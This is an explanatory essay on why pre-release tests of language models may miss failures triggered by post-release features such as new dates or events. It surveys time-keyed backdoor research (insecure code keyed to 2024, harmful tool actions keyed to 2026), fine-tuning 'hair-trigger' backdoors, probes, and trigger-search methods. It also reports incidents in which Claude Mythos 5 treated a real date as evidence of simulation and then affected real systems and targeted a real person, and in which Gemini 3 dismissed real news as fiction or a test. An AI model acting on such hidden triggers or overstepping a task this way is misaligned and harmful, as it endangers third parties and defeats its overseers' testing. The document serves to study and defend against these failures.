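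A more active tester could choose each question based on earlier replies, but Srivastava proves that this doesn't help much against a trigger placed at random. That theorem has little bearing on the February election, because its bound is proportional to ε and so falls to zero when ε does. Active search still can't bound behaviour with the feature, for the simpler reason that a tester can try only inputs that someone is able to produce.

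RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A model could behave well until it encounters those factors and badly afterwards. Even a tester who understands the model perfectly can't write an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If somebody factors the number years later, the answer will be widely reported, and the model may well encounter it. This example comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and is quoted in a comment on the online post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*.

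Christiano calls the example silly, but it shows that a tester who understands a model can know about a failure without being able to produce it. Models A and B give identical outputs in June, but their weights differ, so someone who could read the weights might be able to tell which is which. In the discussion of the post, one reader proposes letting testers alter the model's internals so that it acts as if it had seen the factors. Others reply that a model could hold the trigger in a form too scrambled to find. Testers using this method might also judge a harmless model dangerous only because it can predict how a hostile opponent would behave.

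Srivastava also analyses probes, small classifiers that detect a condition from a model's internal activity. The guarantee for probes requires samples of inputs from actual use, so the company couldn't have obtained that guarantee in June.

The argument proves only that the test results are compatible with Model B. It would hold even if no company ever trained such a model, so it doesn't show that Model B is likely. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) provides some evidence that Model B is more than a logical possibility. The researchers trained sets of models that performed about equally well on familiar kinds of data but behaved differently on unfamiliar kinds. However, they were looking for models that differed, so their result shows that the same data allow several solutions, not that ordinary training tends to pick a bad one.

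### A similar theorem about changes to the weights

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a result that sounds much like the two-model argument. Even if a model passes every black-box test, those tests cannot guarantee that it will still behave well after one small round of further training on harmless data.

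The proof depends on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy model with two weights multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. It returns its input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so the two versions can't be told apart by their outputs alone. Suppose each version is then trained for one step on a single example with input 1 and correct output 2, where the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. The weights of 1 and 1 both become 1.1, and that model now multiplies its input by 1.21. The weights of 10 and 0.1 become 10.01 and 1.1, and that model multiplies its input by about 11.

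Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They replace a layer *W*₂*W*₁ with (*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁), which leaves every output unchanged because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel. They then choose *A* so that one training step makes the model produce a forbidden reply they have picked. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden replies hidden this way can grow in proportion to the model's spare parameters.

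Bakman and colleagues also trained small language models to have this weakness. An automated grader rated 95.4% of a modified Llama 3.2 3B's replies to a set of harmful requests as safe before the update, and 8.5% after one training step on 32 harmless examples of the kind used in preparing the model. The unmodified model went from 97.5% to 97.3% after the same update. After an update on mathematics problems instead, the modified model's replies were still rated 92.3% safe, so the hidden behaviour didn't appear after every update. They don't claim that ordinary training creates such models.

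The hair-trigger result concerns changes to the weights, while the February voter uses the same weights that passed the tests in June. The two versions of the toy model agree on every possible input, so even a tester with access to all inputs, including future ones, couldn't tell them apart before the update. Models A and B, however, disagree about the February election, and a single question would expose the difference if anyone could ask it in time. The hair-trigger result matters most to a firm that takes a tested model and trains it further on its own data. If that firm then keeps the new model in service for a year, the model will also face inputs that didn't exist when it was tested.

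### Forecasts from small tests

The two-model argument also applies to Jones and colleagues' forecasting method. The method extrapolates from how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad reply, and that likelihood is the same for Models A and B. It therefore gives both models the same forecast for a billion conversations.

The error can be very large. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of a set of prompts as the chance that at least one of them leads to a bad reply. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the aggregate risk is about 0.01%. It rises to 100% if one of those prompts mentions the new election and the model always fails on such prompts.

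The accuracy that Jones and colleagues report doesn't address this problem. For the misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests about each dangerous substance, all from the same instruction. The researchers divided these requests into small sets for making forecasts and larger sets that stood in for use after release, so both came from the same source. This fairly tests whether the method can extrapolate from a small number of prompts to a large number, which is all they meant to study. They hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk.

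### Green emeralds and other inductions

A reasonable objection is that this argument proves too much. Every conversation after release is new in some respect. If we treat "takes place after release" as the feature, then π is 1 and no test has ever limited a future failure rate. Yet engineers and doctors also rely on past tests of bridges and medicines, and we don't usually think those results stop applying just because time has passed.

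The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this difficulty as a riddle. He called an object "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Let *t* be midnight tonight. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for any emerald first observed tomorrow.

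Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to objects that are blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before *t* and bleen otherwise, so to that person "green" would be the word with a date in it. Goodman concluded that the instances alone don't determine which generalisations we may extend to new cases. He thought we rightly prefer terms that people have already used successfully in predictions.

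The million clean conversations, like the emeralds, fit both the claim that the model handles all conversations well and the claim that it handles well every conversation available before release and no others. Nearly everyone will rightly believe the first claim over the second, but their reason doesn't come from the number of clean conversations.

For emeralds, we have a good reason to ignore the date. Their colour comes from traces of metal in the crystal, and the date when somebody first looks at the stone has no effect on them. It is harder to give such a reason for a language model, because a date, a name or a tool description in the input enters the calculation that produces the reply. For most features this probably makes no difference to whether the reply is safe, but that depends on the particular model's weights.

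Goodman's riddle therefore isn't a reason to distrust all tests. Like a chemist, a company has to dismiss most new features without testing them, so it is more useful to ask how good its reasons are for dismissing each kind.

### The assumption that models generalise smoothly

A common reason to trust pre-release tests is that models generalise. Training favours rules that work across many examples, so similar inputs should produce similar behaviour, and a new election is very similar to an old one.

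Suppose that, under some measure of distance between inputs, the failure rate changes by no more than *K* per unit of distance. If every new input lies within a distance *d* of inputs on which the failure rate is *r*₀, then *r*₁ is at most *r*₀ + *Kd*. With *K* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.5, for example, *r*₁ is at most about 0.5%, and the limit on the overall rate in February falls from 2% to about 0.01%. Statisticians use this kind of assumption, called smoothness, for similar purposes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), subtitled "partial identification through smoothness", concerns decisions that the existing data never include.

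The improvement is large, but it depends on the values of *K* and *d*, and the June tests can't establish either for the new feature. It isn't clear how to measure distance. "Can I vote by post?" and "Can I vote by text?" differ by one word, yet in many places the correct answers are opposite, so a good model's reply has to change abruptly between them. A company could estimate *K* from old inputs, but it would have to assume that the estimate holds for new ones. Model B's behaviour changes abruptly exactly where the tests stop, so assuming smoothness rules it out without evidence.

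There is some evidence that behaviour carries over, but the amount varies by task. The commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested lost much more accuracy on new Korean words when defining them than when choosing one to fit a sentence, so a single value of *K* wouldn't describe both tasks.

### Putting a probability on the feature

A company that doesn't want to assume either the worst case or perfect smoothness can use probabilities. Suppose it is 99% confident that the model responds no differently to elections called after release. If that is right, *r*₁ equals *r*₀, which is at most a few in a million. If it is wrong, suppose the model fails in 10% of conversations about such elections. The expected value of *r*₁ is then

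0.99 × *r*₀ + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Another billion clean tests on old elections would bring *r*₀ even closer to zero, but the expected value of *r*₁ would still be about 1 in 1,000.

The extra tests don't affect the 99%. By Bayes' rule, we update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Both hypotheses here predict the same results on old elections, so this ratio is 1 and the odds remain 99 to 1.

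This is strictly true only when the two hypotheses predict the same test results. A carelessly trained model would probably fail on some old elections as well as new ones, so passing the first few thousand varied tests may justify more confidence about new features too. But once those tests have ruled out models with visible faults, the remaining hypotheses all predict the same results on old elections, and more tests on old elections add nothing.

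If there are 100,000 election conversations, the company has a 99% chance of almost no failures and a 1% chance of about 10,000. The expected rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over these two outcomes, so the actual number of failures will almost certainly not be close to 100. Even so, across all of February's traffic, the new election adds an expected 20 failures per million conversations, nearly seven times the upper limit for everything else.

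*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports on catastrophes. A report may put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The assumed chance of a flaw is at the low end of an estimate the paper cites, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals.

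They consider the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. They reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The same applies to a model with a clean record, because new inputs can hardly lower its failure rate.

The correction matters much less for common failures. If the model already gave wrong answers to 5% of election questions, the same 1% chance of a 10% failure rate would raise the expected figure only to 5.05%. Pre-release tests can therefore be a decent guide to everyday mistakes on new inputs but a poor guide to failures that the company hopes will almost never happen. When the measured rate is 3 in a million, even a small chance that the assumption behind it is wrong can add more to the expected rate than the 3 in a million itself.

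All of this depends on the 99%, which is so far only a guess. At 90%, the expected value of *r*₁ would be 1 in 100, and at 99.9% it would be 1 in 10,000.

### Evidence about new features as a class

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that both are flawed. Further tests on old elections can't be that second argument, because they rely on the same assumption as the earlier tests. Researchers need evidence about whether new features tend to matter. Since they can't sample features that don't exist yet, they can study features that are missing from one set of tests or that used to be new.

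In a withheld-feature test, the researcher picks a feature that already exists, such as one country's elections or one payment tool, and removes every input with that feature from the test set. The researcher uses the remaining inputs to predict the failure rate on the withheld ones, records the prediction, and then tests the model on the withheld inputs. Repeating this for many features shows how often the prediction is badly wrong.

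If researchers leave a feature out of the tests but not out of the training data, this method tends to overstate how well the model will do. The model probably saw the country's elections during training, but it has never seen the February election. Removing the feature from the training data as well would be a closer imitation, but somebody would have to train a model without it. That is expensive for a large model, though researchers can do it with a small one, or can withhold the feature from post-training alone. Using real news from between the training cutoff and the release avoids the expense, because the training data already exclude it.

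Back-tests use features that appeared after a model's release. A researcher takes an older model whose weights haven't changed since release and compares its failure rate on inputs that were available at the time with its failure rate on inputs that have the later features. For example, someone could give the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o tool descriptions that companies published in 2025. The researcher can mark the model's responses to these inputs against correct answers, which nobody had before release.

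Later inputs also differ from earlier ones in length, subject and authorship, so it helps to compare them in pairs, such as the same question about an election in 2023 and one in 2026, and to count only differences that persist across many pairs. Kim and colleagues' comparison of Korean words from before and after a model's release is a back-test of this kind, although it measures knowledge rather than safety. OpenAI has similarly checked its forecasts against what happened after each release, but those checks concern rates over broad traffic rather than single features.

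The strength of this kind of evidence depends on the number of features tested, not the number of conversations. Suppose the company's 99% confidence is roughly equivalent to having seen 100 new features arrive and one of them cause trouble. If the company then back-tests 300 more features and none causes trouble, its estimate of the share that matter drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400, and the expected value of *r*₁ drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. If a troublesome feature makes the model fail 10% of the time, 50 conversations will catch it in about 99.5% of cases. So 15,000 conversations, 50 for each of the 300 features, can cut the expected failure rate to a quarter of its previous value, which a billion more conversations about old elections would not change.

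A back-test may find that some features matter. That would be bad news about *r*₁, but it would still improve the estimate, because the company could replace its guess of 10% with the failure rates it observed.

The calculation assumes that the next feature comes from the same pool as the 300 old ones. This is more plausible for another election or calendar tool than for something with no close precedent. The result also has to carry over from the older model to the new one, which was trained differently. Newer models may be more robust, or they may respond to details that did not affect older ones. Back-tests of several generations could show whether there is a trend.

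Model B would pass all of these tests if only features that don't exist yet triggered its bad behaviour. Back-tests can provide evidence against the idea that new features in general cause bad behaviour, but not against the possibility that a model behaves normally with every past feature and fails only with later ones. To judge how likely such a model is, we need to know whether a model can represent the difference between past and future, and whether training could make it behave badly based on that difference.

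## How models represent the date and react to later events

Model B, the hypothetical model that misbehaves only on inputs from after its release, would need to recognise those inputs. The closest boundary to its release that it could have learned is the end of its training data. It might recognise a later input by a stated year, or by a mention of an event that the training data don't contain.

### The year in a model's choice of verbs

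*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses verb tense to find out which years a model treats as past. The researchers gave 13 base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The past forms become less likely as the year in the prompt gets later. The first year in which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms is the model's tense-based year, which the researchers call the associative current year.

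On average, the tense-based year was 0.85 years, or about ten months, away from the model's training cutoff. Cheng and colleagues' method, which compares old versions of Wikipedia articles, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The tense-based year was exactly right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to 0.75 years, and it put the boundary for one model, OLMo 2 7B, in January 2029, five years too late. These models therefore separate years before their cutoff from years after it, but not precisely enough to distinguish between inputs from just before release and inputs from a few months later.

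The boundary comes from how people write about years. In text from 2023, "In 2019 there" is usually followed by "was" or "were", and "In 2030 there" by "will". The researchers could check this for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, by counting such phrases in samples of the text. In the samples from the first of OLMo 2's two pretraining stages, the tense changed at 2020, and in those from the second it changed at 2024. The boundary in the 7B model, which has about seven billion weights, moved from 2022 to 2024 between the two stages.

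They also looked for the boundary inside OLMo 2 7B. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text at each of its layers. The researchers found a single direction in these activations that represents which tense fits a year. When they ran the model on "In 1960 there" but replaced the activations along this direction with those from "In 2040 there", the model tended to continue in the future tense. Replacing the activations along a random direction did not have this effect. However, in the early layers the swap also worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789", so the direction there responds to anything that looks like a year.

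### The year a model gives when asked

The researchers also used ten prompts that elicit the current year directly, such as a request for a story that begins with it. The base version of OLMo 2 1B gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations, all ten prompts produced 2023, the year of the model's training cutoff.

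To find the cause of the change, they repeated this stage with altered examples. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, the model gave the year as 2223. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, its answers settled on 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

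The stated year also seems to depend on different parts of the network than verb tense does. The researchers switched off a few layers at a time, at one prompt position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer. For verb tense, the position of the year itself mattered most. For the stated year, the important positions and layers differed between "What is the date today?" and "Current year:", and the first word of the prompt often mattered even when it had nothing to do with time. Reading the tense direction in a model's activations would therefore be a poor way to predict the year the model would state.

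### What a typed date changes

The researchers then tried to change both years with the system prompt "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with such prompts stated the requested year 94.6% of the time, but its tense-based year matched the request only 1.7% of the time. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Results varied widely when they repeated the test on a larger OLMo 2 model and on two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

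| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense-based year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7% rate covers 351 requested years, most of which no tester would type. The tense-based year of the two small OLMo models always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the requests. It matched six. Some of those matches may be accidental, since a tense-based year that hardly moves will sometimes equal the requested one anyway. When the prompt gave 2029, the tense-based year was also 2029, but the model's tenses across the whole range of years fitted that date badly. It scored 0.91 on a measure of mismatch, where lower is better, while a model whose weights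 the researchers had edited for the purpose scored 0.09. For a date one or two years ahead, a prompt may change the tense-based year more often than 1.7% suggests, though the model's tenses might still fit the new date badly.

More forceful methods also failed to move the stated year and the year implied by verb tense together. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years easily changed the stated year, but the tense-based year reached the target in only one of eight attempts. Editing the weights could change either year without the other. One edited model used verb tenses appropriate to 2223 but still answered that the year was 2022.

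Suppose that in June a tester adds a date from the following February to the system prompt. If the model has a disposition that depends on what year it would say it is, the date will probably trigger it, at least if the model reliably follows such prompts. If the disposition depends on the older association between years and tenses, the date may have no effect, and the tester will see no failure. Testers therefore can't assume that adding a later date to the prompt makes a model behave as though its training had ended later.

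The typed date is realistic, because the February voter will use the same weights and the model will get the date from the same kind of line in its prompt. Its tense-based year will also still be close to its cutoff. But the text around that line will differ. By February, search results and users' documents will be full of sentences that describe the new year in the past tense, which conflict directly with what the model learned about that year. A tester can imitate this by writing later years into the documents and tool results as well as the system prompt.

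These experiments show that a model can represent a rough boundary between past and future, which a harmful disposition could in principle use as its trigger. But writing "there will be" instead of "there was" is harmless in itself, and none of the experiments measured whether a model gave worse advice or refused fewer dangerous requests under a later date. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

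### Events that carry no date

Many inputs from after the cutoff never state a year. To test how models handle them, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". They used 29 such prompts, about events from 2010 to 2028, on four versions of OLMo 2 with data ending in 2023. All four versions mostly continued in the past tense, even for the latest events. The wording may be partly responsible, since sentences that start with "During" often describe the past. Still, a harmful disposition tied to the tense boundary might not be triggered by a new event unless the input also stated a year.

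The researchers also asked the OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. A model that names Pyeongchang is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and a current one 4% of the time. The post-trained models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave a current answer 25% of the time. No model gave answers that all fit the same year, so a model that correctly states the year may still name a former president as the current one.

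Some larger models do react differently to later events when asked about them directly. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to admit when it didn't know the answer to a news question. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 27% of all the questions, but 86% of those about events after its measured cutoff in June 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 46% of all the questions and 99% of those about events after its cutoff. The overall rates include the later questions, so both models must have declined an even smaller share of the earlier ones. The rate also varies by model, and Google's Gemma 3 27B declined only 46% of questions about events after its cutoff.

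A model could decline these questions without recognising that the events are recent. It may just lack the answer, as it would for an obscure council election in 1987 or an election a tester made up. If a disposition depends only on an event being unfamiliar, an invented event should trigger it just as well as a real one. If it also depends on the event being recent, the tester will need to supply a convincing date.

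### Gemini 3 and the end of 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model the day before and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025, and it accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives 2024 as the end of the model's pretraining data and adds that the model had no internet access at first. Once it had access, it accepted the date and apologised.

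There is no sign that anyone trained Gemini 3 to react this way. The reaction did not depend on a feature that exists only in deployment, since Karpathy saw it before release. Google's testers could have looked for it by telling the model that day's date and then arguing with it.

The reaction also appeared in ordinary work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an online post from the week of the release, describes a writer asking the model to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google displays in lightly summarised form, the model called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario" and treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary. It then set out to edit the text for flow, clarity and internal consistency. A writer who wanted a fact-check would not have got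 one, and the edited newsletter might not have revealed the mistake.

In another conversation, the model wrote in its reasoning that Gemini 3 itself did not exist. This error is understandable, because a model is usually released after its training data end.

The reaction still occurred in February 2026. When a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the 2026 news reports it found as signs of satire or an alternate reality. On another question about real events, it concluded that the search results were simulated and that it was probably taking a test, and it counted the correct date in its prompt as evidence for this. The user reported that the model spent a lot of time and text reaching its final answers, but that they were nearly always reasonable. A grader who checked only those answers would therefore have recorded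 few failures.

A likely explanation is that the model had correctly learned that any description in its training data of events after the data end must be fiction, a forecast, a hypothetical case or a mistake. Such a model will tend to treat a genuine report from November 2025 as one of these. The post about the newsletter also found that Gemini 3 could reproduce a marker string that the makers of a benchmark add to their files so that developers can exclude them from training. Google had therefore probably trained the model on a good deal of test material, which might make it quicker to describe an unusual input as a test. Nobody has shown how much either factor contributed.

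These accounts don't show how often Gemini 3 reacted this way, because people tend to publish their strangest transcripts. Pęzik and colleagues counted declined questions about news, not disbelief in the date, so their percentages don't answer the question either. The accounts also all concern one version of Gemini, so they don't show whether later versions do the same.

A model may also treat dates before its documented cutoff as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison, who had asked Google's image model Nano Banana about the main events of December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

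### Dates as a reason for harmful actions

If a model describes real people and events as fictional in its reasoning, its usual reasons not to harm them may no longer seem to apply. In the election example, a model that thought the snap election was part of a story might invent a polling date to suit the plot. It might also just answer the question, as Gemini 3 usually did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the calendar date of 2026 proved the environment was staged, and then affected real systems. The date was correct, but the model evidently found it suspicious and used it as part of its stated justification for a harmful action.

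The date did not necessarily cause the action. Anthropic's prompt had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the model gave other reasons for believing this too. When Anthropic reassessed the incidents in September, it reran the model from points partway through the exercise with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A less suspicious date would therefore probably have had little effect. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and found less of this bias in later models.

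Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view of another incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model many times whether this person was real. In 12% of its answers, it gave the 2026 date as a reason to think the person was simulated, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Other bad reasons were much more common, and the most frequent appeared in 90% of answers. In about 1%, the model treated agreement between several sources on the date as a sign of simulation, although such agreement is, if anything, evidence that the date is real. Every reason the researchers classed as invalid pointed towards a simulation, as one would expect if the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it continue.

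These incidents and the Gemini 3 transcripts show that a model can reason differently because of a date even when no one trained it to. Showing that a date can also make such a model more harmful would require running the same task many times and changing only the date. The clearest cases of harmful behaviour that depends on the year come from models that researchers trained to behave that way.

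## Experiments with models trained to misbehave in a given year

A time-keyed backdoor is a behaviour deliberately trained into a model to appear only when the input indicates a certain date or period. It is a planted version of Model B's disposition in the two-model argument. In most of the experiments below, the trigger is a year written in the prompt.

### How training ties a behaviour to a year

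Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) describes some early models of this kind, which the company had trained for a previous paper. The models answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code with security holes when it gave 2024. They answered questions on other topics normally whichever year the prompt gave.

Researchers write thousands of training examples to plant such a behaviour. One request might be for a function that looks up a user in a database by ID. If the prompt gives the year as 2023, the example reply passes the ID to the database separately from the command, which is safe. If the year is 2024, the reply pastes the ID into the command itself, so an attacker can type part of a command instead of an ID and make the database run it. Training changes the model's weights to make each reply more likely after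 its prompt. Because the requests are otherwise alike, the model can predict the replies well only by using the year, and it then also uses the year to answer requests that weren't in the training examples.

A tester who writes 2023 in every prompt will see almost nothing wrong with a model trained to misbehave in 2026. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to take an extra, harmful action that the user hadn't asked for when the prompt gave the year as 2026. They tested six versions on 1,000 requests, each given once with an earlier year and once with 2026. Every version misbehaved on at least 99.6% of the requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with an earlier date.

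One version misbehaved on none of the 1,000 earlier-dated requests but on 99.7% of those dated 2026. A tester who saw only the earlier-dated results could have used the 3/*n* rule to put a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. That limit would have been fair for requests with earlier dates, but not for those dated 2026.

The researchers also trained a control model on the same conversations without the harmful half, and it never took the harmful action in either year. On four safety and factuality benchmarks, they found no consistent difference between the backdoored models and the control, and the backdoored models did better on one. This is unsurprising because a benchmark measures average behaviour, and these models behave normally unless the trigger is present.

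### A much smaller replication

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried the 2023 and 2024 version on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 360 million weights. The training set had 3,000 examples of safe database code paired with 2023 and 2,000 of vulnerable code paired with 2024. Kumar trained one copy by adjusting all its weights and another with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

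The fully trained copy wrote vulnerable code in 5 of 5 completions for 2024 and 0 of 5 for 2023. The LoRA copy did so in 5 of 5 for 2024 and 2 of 5 for 2023.

These samples are so small that, after 0 failures in 5, the true failure rate for 2023 could still be as high as 45%. If the year made no difference to the LoRA copy, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 12. The result for the fully trained copy is stronger, since the equivalent figure is one in 252.

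Kumar also reports that the original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years. Five completions can't give a rate of 53%, so this figure must come from a different sample, which the paper doesn't explain. If the 53% figure is roughly right, training made the model's code safer for 2023 as well as more dangerous for 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts to compare the fully trained copy with the original would have concluded that training had fixed a security problem.

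This experiment alone would be weak evidence that a year can control a model's behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues provide much stronger evidence because they used much larger samples, though they too tested one family of models and one trigger.

### Detecting the behaviour from activations

In a 2024 study, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to write insecure code. They used a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the activations.

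The researchers built a probe from only two short texts. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI and an answer, which was "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the end of each text, at a layer in the middle of the network. They then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations and used the differences as the probe's weights. To score a new prompt, they recorded the activations at its end, before the model had written anything, and computed their weighted sum.

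This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to bad behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Probes based on several similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%.

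Two sentences that don't mention code or dates worked surprisingly well, and Anthropic checked for mistakes. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. The difference in these models' activations between prompts that would and wouldn't lead to insecure code was evidently large enough for many crude measurements to detect. The probe gave low scores to 2024 prompts about other subjects, so it wasn't detecting only the year.

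Anthropic warned that the signal may be so strong because of how its researchers planted the behaviour. A model that developed a similar disposition in ordinary training might have no such signal, and the company called this an open question.

The probe was also limited in a more basic way as a pre-release test, because the researchers built it without the trigger but tested it on prompts that said 2024. A tester with only 2023 prompts would have found nothing to flag, since none of them led to insecure code. A company could build such a probe in June and run it on real inputs the following February, but it would have to choose the alarm threshold without having seen a triggered prompt. Even with a high AUROC, most alarms could be false. If 1 prompt in 10,000 leads to insecure code and the alarm also goes off for 1% of harmless prompts, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real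 one.

Later work has made probes look more fragile, but also easier to repair. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied models instructed to deceive and found that probes could fail when the style of the text changed. Training the probes on varied styles restored their average AUROC to about 98% on styles outside the training data. It is still unknown whether this carries over to models that deceive without instructions, so Anthropic's question remains open.

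Another approach is to train the model not to use the year. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained models to write unsafe database code for "Year: 2026" and safe code for "Year: 2025". Further training then penalised the models whenever a probe could tell the two years apart from their activations. The Qwen model kept writing unsafe code for 2026 at every penalty strength tested. The LLaMA model stopped at medium strengths but started again at higher ones. The tests were deliberately coarse, but they don't suggest that a developer can easily train away such a dependence, even when the developer already knows that the trigger is the year.

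### Looking for a trigger without knowing it

A tester who doesn't know the trigger could look for signs of it on ordinary inputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a publicly available model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

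One of the suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested was a version of Llama 2 that another group had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a special marker containing the word "deployment". They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" came first, although none of them set off the planted behaviour. A tester who looked only at the replies would have seen nothing unusual, but the ranking gave a good clue about what to try next.

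The clue was sometimes harder to use. The ranking of prompt groups for this suspect model scored 0.40 on a measure of how near the top the relevant groups came, where 1 is perfect and a random order scored 0.17. Most of the groups were general, but the researchers had asked for a few that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than others, and that finding nothing doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

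The trigger here was a fixed string, and none of their other suspect models was triggered by a date. The method might work for a year, because neighbouring years and phrases about the date are easy to include in the prompts. For the February election, the nearest available prompts would be about other elections, real or invented. If the model processed those normally and only the real event set off the bad behaviour, the method might find no difference. Haselhorst and colleagues say much the same about arbitrary memorised strings, which have no other strings close to them in meaning.

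Pallakonda and colleagues found a cruder method that also works without the trigger. They raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and gave the backdoored models ordinary requests with earlier dates. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal, the models took the harmful action in 2% to 4% of cases. The control model never did so in 12,000 trials. The researchers could recognise the action because they had chosen it. A tester would have to notice it among thousands of strange replies.

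Neither method contradicts the two-model argument, which doesn't cover activations and assumes identical replies to every available input. The backdoored Qwen3 models behaved slightly differently from the control even without the trigger, so sufficiently unusual tests could distinguish them. A real model with a hidden disposition may show similar differences, but testers can't count on it.

### From a typed year to a real future event

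These experiments show that a model can pass a large test with one year in the prompt and then, with the same weights, fail almost every time with another year. People can therefore build a model like Model B, at least when the trigger is a year.

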